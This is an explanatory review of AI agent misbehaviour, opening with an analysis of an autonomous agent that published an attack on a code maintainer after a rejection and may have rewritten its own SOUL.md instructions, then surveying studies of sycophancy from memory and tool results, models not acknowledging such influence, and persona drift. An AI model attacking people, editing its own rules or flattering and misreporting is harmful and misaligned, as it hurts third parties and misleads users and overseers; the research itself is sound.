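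Shambaugh has to rely on weaker clues for that choice. The operator denied giving the order, but had every reason to deny it. The agent wrote in a comment that its operator had told it only after the incident to stop wasting time on arguments. It also seemed to claim there that it had deployed itself, so Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. It also left the attack online after apologising, and an attentive operator would probably have taken it down.

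But there are also reasons to suspect that the operator was involved. The operator was anonymous, made only a half-hearted apology and kept the agent running for days. They could have sent it messages at any time and might have enjoyed the publicity. Profit could also have been a motive, since somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely responsible. One reader of his blog doubted that the agent had acted alone because the attack's tone was so different from that of its earlier posts. The reader suspected that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally.

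Past experience with such agents is also a reason for caution. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in early 2026 for posts in which agents appeared to plot and philosophise. 404 Media found that a huge amount of this was human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans were behind 54% of activity on the site, but adds that it is unclear whether they posted by hand or told their agents what to post.

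A 75% probability of autonomy seems defensible, but it depends heavily on the operator's honesty. If we set aside the operator's statement, the remaining evidence is about equally easy to explain with or without one short instruction.

### Who wrote the file

Shambaugh divides the 75% scenario into two versions but doesn't give separate odds for them. In one, the operator wrote the combative file and then failed to supervise the agent. In the other, the agent rewrote its own file over many sessions until it had a personality that nobody had chosen. Telling operators to write better files would help prevent the first but not the second, because the agent could still rewrite a good file into a bad one.

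The operator was unsure when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had appeared. The operator assumed that the agent's files had changed when it spent time on Moltbook early on.

This could have happened. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent that joins Moltbook adds the site to its regular tasks and fetches new instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes. It then reads other agents' posts, and Fortune (2026) notes that each post it reads enters its context window and can prompt more of the same. Agents there did complain about humans. But the agent would also have had to open SOUL.md and write the line into it, and the operator has produced no record of such an edit. The file's instructions also required the agent to tell the user about any change to it.

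The two lines also look more like human writing than most of the file does. "Champion Free Speech" misspells "amendment", and language models rarely make spelling mistakes. "Don't stand down" has a curly apostrophe in the copy that Shambaugh published, while every other apostrophe in the file is straight. Shambaugh had noticed that the operator's statement also had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had straight ones, and he took this as a sign that the operator had used a word processor. By that reasoning, the operator may also have written "Don't stand down", the most important line in the file. This is weak evidence, since the agent could have copied the line from a web page or from a message the operator sent, and some models produce curly apostrophes themselves.

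Other lines look as if a model wrote them. One, "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", refers to the agent as "I", although most of the file addresses it as "you". The most natural explanation is that someone asked the agent to make itself blunter and it wrote the line in its own voice. If the ready-made request in OpenClaw's guide, which shares the phrase about charm, was already in circulation, the operator could have pasted it in and forgotten about it. The agent would then have edited its own file on a human's instructions, and a long random drift would not be needed to explain the result.

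Shambaugh's best guess is also that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added others. The file the agent posted in its final blog entry matches the operator's version but lacks the last few lines. This is weak confirmation, because the operator controlled both the agent and the blog.

### Records and reruns that would settle it

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent for the history of its SOUL.md. The operator provided one version. A dated list of edits, showing whether each came from the agent's tools or from someone logged in to the machine, would answer most questions about authorship. Such a list is not hard to keep. Bau Lab, a research group that runs its own OpenClaw agents, has a public dashboard of edits to the agents' files.

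The session transcript from the night of the attack would show whether the operator sent a message between the rejection and the post. It would also show what else was in the context by then, including any notes from Moltbook and whatever remained of the previous eight hours' work. The operator could have edited the transcript, but the companies whose models the agent used might hold copies of some of these requests to check it against.

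Researchers could also rerun the encounter a few hundred times, giving an agent the published file, a blog, the same code and Shambaugh's comment, and count the attacks. They could then repeat the test with the default file, with only "Don't stand down" removed from the published file, or with an added instruction to ask before publishing anything about a person. In another condition, Shambaugh's comment would reject the code because the gain was too fragile, without mentioning AI. If attacks were common with the published file and stopped when "Don't stand down" was removed, that line would deserve the blame it has received. If they continued, the more likely causes would be the rest of the file, the blog or the reason for the rejection.

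The operator regularly switches models, so nobody outside knows which one wrote the attack. A researcher would have to test several, and a model that behaved well in every run might not be the one that wrote it. A record of the model ID for each request would identify the model, which researchers could then test if the company still offered it.

Reruns could show how often an agent with this file attacks people on its own, and a high rate would make the operator's story more believable. Only the transcript from the virtual machine could show whether the operator typed an instruction that night, and the operator has not released it.

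## Sycophancy from memory and history, and its relation to hostility

If Musk was right about Grok, some hostile output is sycophancy towards a hostile audience. To judge that idea, we need to know how context makes a model sycophantic. Researchers have tested real chat histories, stored memories and the tool results that agents read. All three can cause sycophancy, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

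Sycophancy also takes several forms. *Agreement sycophancy* covers flattery and undeserved approval, as when a student asks whether he was wrong to skip his sister's graduation to watch football and the model says he did nothing wrong. *Perspective sycophancy* is echoing a user's views, as when the model slants an explanation of tax policy towards the politics the user revealed last week. A model can also yield to pushback, dropping a correct factual answer when the user says "I don't think so".

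### Two weeks of real conversations

The terms agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy come from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier tests had used short prompts with no conversation history, so the researchers collected histories from 38 US college students. For about two weeks, the students used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, asking it whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had a single continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens.

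To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum in which readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They rewrote these as situations any student might describe, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's real history, with a memory profile distilled from that history, or with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

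The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change, in percentage points, with each student's history or memory profile.

| Model | No context | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
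| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini went from clearing the user in under a third of cases to clearing him in about three quarters. (The changes are regression estimates. Strictly, they apply to students who were neither men nor liberal, but the differences for other students were not significant.)

A profile of a few lines had a much larger effect on three of the models than the whole conversation it came from, perhaps partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the raw history did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. If so, the figure of 45 points combines the effects of the profile and the instruction, and the profile alone might do much less. Giving a model the instruction with an empty profile would help separate the two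 effects.

Some models also became more sycophantic after the synthetic conversations, which covered facts and writing tasks and contained nothing about the user. The rise was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figure is shaky because the model produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those. A model close to breaking down might also fail to identify what the user did wrong, so some of the measured rise may not be sycophancy.

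In the test of perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. They also rated how accurately the model guessed their politics from the history, on a scale of −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if it declined to guess.

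History alone made no significant difference. But for each extra point of accuracy in the model's guess at a student's views, its explanations were 0.20 points closer to those views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one therefore went with explanations about 0.4 and 0.24 points closer, respectively. This makes sense because a model can't echo views it hasn't detected, and a history full of statistics homework reveals little about a student's views on abortion. The evidence is modest, though, because the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, and the regression doesn't account for students who rate everything generously.

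### Profiles that match the user

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only *inappropriate agreement*, which means accepting a claim that needed correction or at least a caveat. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, labelled each by how well founded its claim was, and sent them to 14 models with different preceding contexts.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so profile-like text alone does not explain the rise. Chats that revealed a person's character raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even if that person was not the current user. When 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding separated the matching profile from the message, the total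 rise was only 2.42 points.

The technical conversation by itself lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas three of Jain and colleagues' models became more sycophantic after neutral text. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different filler and had only one model in common, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A question about a family quarrel also leaves more room for tact than a false claim does. But we can't conclude from either study that length alone makes models sycophantic.

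The effect also varied widely by model. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that made the user seem closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages that made the user seem open to it.

### Advisers and debating partners

Personal information can also make a model more critical. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguished a reply's tone from its substance, since a sympathetic reply can still tell the user that she has misunderstood her problem. They gave nine models personal questions, moral conflicts and debates, with and without a randomly chosen description of the user that included details such as age, job and personality. GPT-4o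 mini compared each pair of replies. The table shows how often it rated the personalised reply higher, where 50% means no difference.

| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's framing | Openness to the user's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% | Not measured |
| Moral conflict | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% | Not measured |
| Debate | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 70.4% |

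When the models gave advice, the description made them warmer and vaguer, but also much more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. It could give them grounds to do so. For example, a model that knows a user is very anxious can suggest that her anxiety, rather than her boss, makes Mondays unbearable. In debates, the description made the models more open to the user's side. Extra text alone did not explain this. With Qwen3 235B, neutral text left the comparison at 50.0% when the user disagreed, while a bare list of demographic facts raised it to 83.5%.

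Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information strengthens whatever role the model is playing, adviser or peer. But their design doesn't isolate the role, because the questions and measures changed too. A cleaner test would ask a model the same question in two roles, as the user's adviser and as a friend in an argument. The percentages also show only how often one reply beat another, not by how much.

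Their moral conflicts came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, but the description of the user did not change how the models assigned blame. This is most likely because the descriptions were random and came with no instruction to use them. A random description resembles the mismatched profile that had little effect on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' models, whereas the students' memory profiles came from their own conversations.

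### Yielding to pushback

Kelley and Riedl also had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position for ten rounds while another copy attacked it. The defender switched sides more often as the rounds went on. A description of its opponent did not make switching significantly more likely, but arguments from the opponent's invented personal experience did. The same happened when the defender was supposed to protect a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against the user's wish for extreme workouts.

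Each rebuttal contained an argument of 150 to 200 words, so it is hard to tell in such a test whether a model yielded or was persuaded. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) used pushback without arguments. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. They reversed 4 to 11% of their judgements when asked "Are you sure?" and 15.5 to 34% when the user said the opposite was true.

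On average, the models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of the trials with a contradiction and from wrong to right in 6.1%. They were initially right about 60% of the time, so random reversals would also have lost more correct answers than they gained, but only by a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The results therefore suggest real deference to the user. However, Jittham's figures are inconsistent, because those reversals should have cut accuracy by about 13 points and the reported fall is 6.3. People also do barely better than chance on this task, so it is partly reasonable for a model to reconsider when contradicted.

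### How memory loses the correction

Memory systems add another problem, because they select which parts of an earlier conversation a model sees. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) studies this with a benchmark called MIST. Each test starts with a simulated chat in which a user expresses a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral norm that would excuse a bad action. A model then answers a multiple-choice question that the user's belief would lead it to get wrong. The model sees either the whole chat or only what a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) extracted from it.

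The measure of sycophancy is a conditional probability:

sycophancy = *P*(*y* = *y*\* | *y*⁰ = *ŷ*)

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y*\* is the wrong answer that the user's belief favours, *y*⁰ is the model's answer without context, and *ŷ* is the correct answer. The formula counts only questions that the model answers correctly without context. The table gives the results for the moral questions.

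| Model | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The models went along with the user far more often with a memory system than with the whole chat, even though the memory system gave them less of the user's own text. This is because Mem0 and MemOS take their notes mainly from the user's messages. For example, a user might say that a healthy knee bends to 115 degrees, and the assistant might reply that the normal figure is 135. The stored note may read "User thinks 115° is the maximum" and omit the correction. When the topic comes up again, the model's context includes the user's belief but not the argument against it.

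Bensal and colleagues tested this by changing how the assistant responded to the moral norms in the original chat. When the assistant argued with the user instead of supporting him, sycophancy with the whole chat in context fell from 15.5% to 5.3%. With Zep, which also keeps the assistant's messages, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0 it hardly changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, so the memory retained almost nothing of the assistant's objections. But when the user accepted the correction in his own words, sycophancy with Mem0 was only 6.9%.

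Shortening a conversation does not have to make a model more sycophantic. GPT-5.2's sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8% when Mem0's notes were replaced with a similarly short prose summary that kept track of who had said what. Making summaries longer or shorter had no significant effect. An agent's compaction summary could therefore encourage sycophancy or limit it, depending on whether it includes the agent's corrections. "The user wants to skip the safety tests" preserves only the misconception, while "the user wanted to skip the safety tests and I explained why that was risky" also preserves the correction.

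The results for science and medicine are much weaker. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 4.9% with the whole chat to 7.8% with Mem0. Some of these figures look wrong, because in several conditions GPT-5.2 is reported to have switched to the user's answer more often than it abandoned the correct one, which is impossible under the definitions.

It is also unclear whether the moral questions measure sycophancy. A model that reads a list of the user's values before a moral question might reasonably treat the question as a request for an answer based on those values. When the stored belief was correct, Mem0 led GPT-5.2 to fix 86.7% of the moral questions it had got wrong, so the model may rely on its notes regardless of who they came from. If so, the result for the user is the same, but the remedy would be to improve the notes rather than make the model less agreeable.

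### User preferences in an agent's tool results

An agent can come across a user's opinions when it looks something up during a task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a sycophantic agent could then build the user's mistake into its plan, or report only the tool results that support the user's view. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on accuracy in finance.

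In the experiment, eight models answered questions about company accounts. They were also given invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour, which always pointed to a wrong answer. This information was either in the prompt or in the result of a memory tool call. In another condition, the user contradicted the model's first answer and proposed a wrong one. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on FinanceBench, one of the two sets of questions.

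| Model | No preference | User contradicts | Preference in prompt | Preference in tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 33% |

Openly contradicting GPT-5.2 did not lower its accuracy, but a preference in the prompt lowered it by 38 points, compared with only 4 points for neutral information. A test that only asked "Are you sure?" would not have detected this problem. There are exceptions to the pattern. On the other set of questions, which required more work with tools, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 21 points when it was contradicted and did not fall when the prompt contained a preference.

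A preference in a tool result usually harmed answers less, but the models also acknowledged its influence less often. In the tool-based set, Claude Opus 4.5 never acknowledged that the preference had influenced its answer, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2% of answers. Opus answered 35% of these questions wrongly without any preference and 46% with one, so most of its errors probably had nothing to do with the user's preference and involved no influence to acknowledge.

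A real user might want some of the changed answers. If an analyst always counts leases as debt, an agent that follows her practice is doing its job, as long as it tells her. Zhao and colleagues measured acknowledgement for this reason. An unacknowledged change is harder to defend, because a colleague who receives the figure cannot know that it depends on the analyst's habits.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

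On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and many users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Training had caused the problem, so starting a new chat or deleting memories would not have fixed it.

In a statement copied to its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. The company's tests and a small user trial had looked good.

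OpenAI added that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives more reason to suspect that it can. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, and all of them agreed inappropriately more often when they had a matching profile. Training may therefore set how readily a model flatters people, and memory may give it more information to use when it does.

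The same researchers question the common view that models flatter because people reward flattery. In three collections of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the difference came from cases in which the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, the margin was 23.4 points for unfounded moral or interpersonal claims. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, people chose the less agreeable reply to such claims more often, by 2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button resembles Chatbot Arena more closely, because the person who votes also made the claim.

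### Whether hostility can be a form of agreement

People who make unfounded interpersonal claims are often complaining about someone else, so a model that learns to side with them also learns to side against the absent person. OpenAI saw something like this in GPT-4o. In a passage lennxa reposted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the model tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as by flattery.

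This supports the view that a model accommodates whoever is present, and that its output turns hostile when they are hostile. The letter calling a user's landlord a parasite would be an example. If the model can detect that a user has a low opinion of immigrants, it explains immigration policy in a way that fits that opinion. Grok's instruction to mirror the posts it answered would have had a similar effect in public. In all these cases, the model's hostility towards a third party is also sycophancy towards its audience.

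Researchers could test this view by having a letting agency's manager and one of its tenants each ask the same model to help write a letter about their dispute. If the model calls the tenant a liar when writing for the manager and calls the manager a crook when writing for the tenant, it is accommodating its audience. If it insults the tenant in both letters, the hostility must come from somewhere else, such as an assigned persona or a prejudice in the weights. Grok fits the view only in part, since in one thread it introduced the antisemitism itself.

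Hostility towards the user is much harder to explain as agreement. When Bing compared Matt O'Brien to Hitler, there was nobody in the conversation for it to please. A model that insults a rude user may be matching his tone, but that is different from agreeing with him. If a user writes "you're useless", a sycophantic model should apologise and agree, whereas a model that reciprocates should insult him back. The two tendencies lead to opposite replies to the same message, so they can't be one behaviour, even if a model learned both from human conversation.

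A reply can be both sycophantic and demeaning. For example, a model might agree with a user who writes that he is stupid and that his friends would be better off without him. OpenAI's reference to "validating doubts" may cover cases like this. A sycophancy test that checks only for compliments would miss them.

Models' internal activity gives some further evidence that sycophancy and hostility are separate. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes different persona vectors for sycophancy and "evil", but two such vectors can still overlap a great deal.

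Research on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently found a trade-off between sycophancy and harshness. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, steering Claude towards emotions such as happy and loving made it more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher. If that is right, sycophancy and harshness towards the user are closer to opposites than to two forms of the same thing, and a developer who reduces one may increase the other.

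The same post repeated the test on two open models, with a hundred prompts that included delusions, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. Without steering, Qwen 2.5-32B was sycophantic in about 20% of its replies and Gemma 3 27B in about 17%. Steering towards happy, loving and proud raised sycophancy in both. Steering away from them made Qwen much less sycophantic but harsher, while Gemma did not become harsh at any setting. Gemma may have needed stronger steering, since its steering range was less than half of Qwen's.

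A further experiment asked whether positive emotion leads to sycophancy because it contains a wish for approval. The post's author found a direction for approval-seeking and people-pleasing, *c*, and removed the part it shared with the positive-emotion direction, *p*:

*c*′ = *c* − (*c* · *p*)*p*

Here *p* has length 1, and *c*′ is at right angles to it. Steering along the original *c* raised Qwen's sycophancy to about 80%. Steering along *c*′ did not raise it, and the replies stayed warm. But removing the *c* component from positive emotion instead left a direction that still made the models more sycophantic.

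*The Geometry of Yes* presents *c*′ as a way to reduce sycophancy without making a model harsh. For Qwen, however, sycophancy fell only from about 20% to 18% of prompts, so it is safer to conclude that a model can be warm without becoming more sycophantic, at least in these two cases. The trade-off reported for Claude may then depend on which emotions researchers suppress, and a developer who wants a less flattering model may not have to accept a ruder one.

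## How behaviour changes over long interactions

Many experiments on history and memory compare a model that has a history with one that has none. Jain and colleagues did this with two weeks of students' chats. They found that a long history can make some models more sycophantic, but not whether the change happened on the first day or built up gradually. To find that out, researchers have to test a model at several points as its history grows.

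### Three patterns that people call drift

"Drift" can refer to three patterns. In the invented figures below, three models each start by flattering the user in 10% of their replies.

| Pattern | Start | 5 messages | 50 messages | 100 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual accumulation | 10% | 11% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Early shift that persists | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
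| Movement towards a stable level | 10% | 12% | 24% | 28% | 30% |

Operators need to know whether a model's behaviour changes gradually or within a few messages. A limit on session length, like the one Microsoft set for Bing, works well against gradual change but does little if the model starts flattering the user within five messages, because even short sessions will contain the flattery.

After 100 messages, all three models flatter the user in 28 to 30% of replies, so an experimenter who tested them only at the start and at that point couldn't tell their patterns apart. The Bayesian account predicts a slow start, a fast rise and then a plateau, so someone running a short experiment could see only one of these stages and mistake it for the whole pattern.

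### Attention decay

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an influential early experiment, tested how long chatbots keep following a system prompt. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction. For example, one might have to reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. They used a short program to check whether the new reply followed the instruction.

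The results are averages over 200 conversations, which used pairs of prompts from a set of 100. Over the eight rounds, the model followed its own instruction less and less. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the replies that instruction produced.

To explain this, Li and colleagues looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it calculates the next one. Each of the model's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

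π(*t*) = α₁ + α₂ + … + α*ₛ*

where *s* is the number of tokens in the system prompt, *t* is the number of tokens so far, and each α is one token's weight. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would have 10% of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In the head that Li and colleagues plotted, the share hardly changed while the model was writing a reply, but it dropped sharply from one turn to the next. According to the *attention decay* hypothesis, the model stops following its instruction because the instruction receives less and less of this weight.

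The measurements showed only that attention and obedience fall in the same kind of conversation, and the attention figures came from a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The researchers also tried *split-softmax*, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. With this change, the model followed its instruction better but did worse on a general test of knowledge. This gives the hypothesis some support, but putting more weight on an instruction would probably make a model more obedient whatever had caused its obedience to fall.

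Attention decay also can't explain why a model starts to sound joyful, though it can explain why one stops speaking French. In-context learning explains the joyful tone more easily, since the partner's replies give the model a growing set of examples to imitate.

Researchers still take the hypothesis seriously. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes attention decay as a contributing mechanism and cites two later papers. In one, Robinette and colleagues found that several model architectures followed instructions less well as conversations grew. In the other, Patel and colleagues argue that a model cannot increase its focus on a task when distracting text accumulates. Leins and colleagues also ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD, each telling a friend about the school day. The models'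 portrayal drifted over 28 turns, and none of the five countermeasures they tried stopped the drift completely.

Both experiments measured how well a model keeps to an assigned role. A model that stops speaking French, or stops playing a distracted student, may be returning to the assistant persona, which is the opposite of persona drift. The finding still matters for hostility if the operator relies on the system prompt to prevent it. If a letting agency's prompt tells its agent to stay polite with angry tenants, the agent may follow that instruction less reliably after a long argument than at the start.

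### The case that drift levels off

*Drift No More* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common view that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. In one eight-turn task, a model had to rewrite a passage in exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user repeatedly asked for something chattier. In another task, which ran for about ten turns, the model played a customer booking a flight or returning a purchase.

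At each turn, they compared the model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

Here *q*(*y*) is the tested model's probability for the next token *y*, *p*(*y*) is GPT-4.1's probability for it, and the sum covers every possible token. *D* is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In all three models tested, *D* fluctuated around a roughly constant level.

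Dongre and colleagues explain this with a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays. They fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

A negative *b* means that high values of *D* tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and *D* settles at −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-70B, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.05, so the stable level is about 14.8. The line predicts a fall of about 5.5 at *D* = 20 and a rise of about 5 at *D* = 10.

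However, a negative slope doesn't require a restoring force. In repeated die rolls, a six is usually followed by a lower number and a one by a higher number, though nothing pulls the die back towards the middle. The same line fitted to die rolls has a slope of −1. The slope for Llama-3.1-70B is so close to −1 that *D* could have been varying randomly around a constant level.

Comparing Llama with GPT-4.1 also makes a flat result more likely. They are different models, so they disagree from the first turn, and most of *D* may be this standing disagreement. If a conversation made both models more sycophantic by the same amount, *D* might not rise.

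Their results count against the idea that drift must grow quickly and without limit. They also found that reminding the model of its goal usually reduced *D*. But a model that is stable for ten turns can still change a great deal over two hundred.

### Fifty-seven coding sessions

Ding and colleagues studied much longer interactions for their ContextEcho benchmark. Twenty-nine people donated 57 real sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Most sessions involved software projects, and a few involved research or writing. They ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

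If a researcher interrupts an agent to ask it about itself, the question and answer become part of its context and may affect everything that follows. The ContextEcho software therefore copies the session at a chosen point, asks the copy the question, saves the answer and deletes the copy. The main test has five questions, including which programming language the model likes best and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant). For example, a model gets a 3 if it says it has no personal preferences and a 0 if it names Python as its favourite without hedging.

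Since any long context might change the answers, the researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text, in the style of the "lorem ipsum" that printers use. The filler had the same length and the same arrangement of turns as the real session. The *drift gap* is the difference between the two scores:

drift gap = score after filler − score after real session

The table shows six of the 23 models compared on one session of 1,242 user turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after a real session, so its drift gap was 2.23 − 1.40 = 0.83.

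| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap.

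A model's scores after a real session and after meaningless filler can be nearly equal for different reasons. Llama 3.3 70B sounded like the default assistant in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.1 sounded unlike it in both, and scored lower after filler than Haiku did after a real session. Opus may have seemed stable only because its score had little room to fall.

Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the session, where a step is a single action by the agent. Three of the models shifted within 25 steps. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already 0.68 after one step, and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 after five. Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 after five steps to 0.68 after 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift at any point.

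Tests of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions had similar results. The gap was present at the first of ten evenly spaced points and was about 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Most of these tests used only a fixed-size stretch of the session, which could have hidden a slow build-up. But when the researchers supplied the full history, the gap still didn't grow (it changed by 0.01 from beginning to end, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.18).

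Compaction made little difference either. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02. This makes sense if the shift depends on having real work in the context, because a summary of a coding session is still about coding. Compaction probably won't restore the agent's original manner, but a short exchange that restates the model's role raises the score again.

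ContextEcho therefore supports the second pattern, an early shift that persists. It provides little evidence about attention decay, because the filler draws attention from the system prompt just as a real session does, and the subtraction removes that effect. A comparison with fresh chats may still show some of the effect of length, since scores after real sessions were 0.68 points below those in a fresh chat but only 0.20 below those after filler. If these figures are comparable, about 0.48 points of the drop came from having a long context of any kind, even gibberish.

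### What the drift gap leaves open

The size and direction of the measured effect depend on which model is judging. On the 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.17. When Ding and colleagues compared five judge models, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so the judges' scores conflicted on whether real sessions made the model more or less like an assistant. The consensus of all five was 0.04, about 1% of the scale.

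The disagreement between judges matters most for models that shift only slightly. In a larger check on Haiku 4.5, the gap was 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. All the judges also rated Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as shifting more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple counts of hedging phrases and stated preferences, which need no judge, showed a shift in the same direction. So the effect is probably real for the most susceptible models, but an average over all models is not very informative. Newer models are not consistently steadier. In September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

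Unrelated sessions caused much the same shift as the original session, and so did the original with its parts shuffled. Scores in both conditions were within about 0.02 of those after the original session. The shift therefore isn't a response to anything in particular that the user did. A model that has just read another user's debugging session will name a favourite language as readily as one that has worked for hours with the person asking. "Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this because it suggests a gradual progression.

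In the comparison of 23 models, every model also continued a session that Claude had produced, so GPT-4.1 read Claude's replies as if they were its own. Part of its gap may come from imitating Claude's manner. The 25 Codex sessions broaden the evidence and had a smaller effect on Claude Sonnet 5, but the researchers haven't tested all 23 models on their own sessions.

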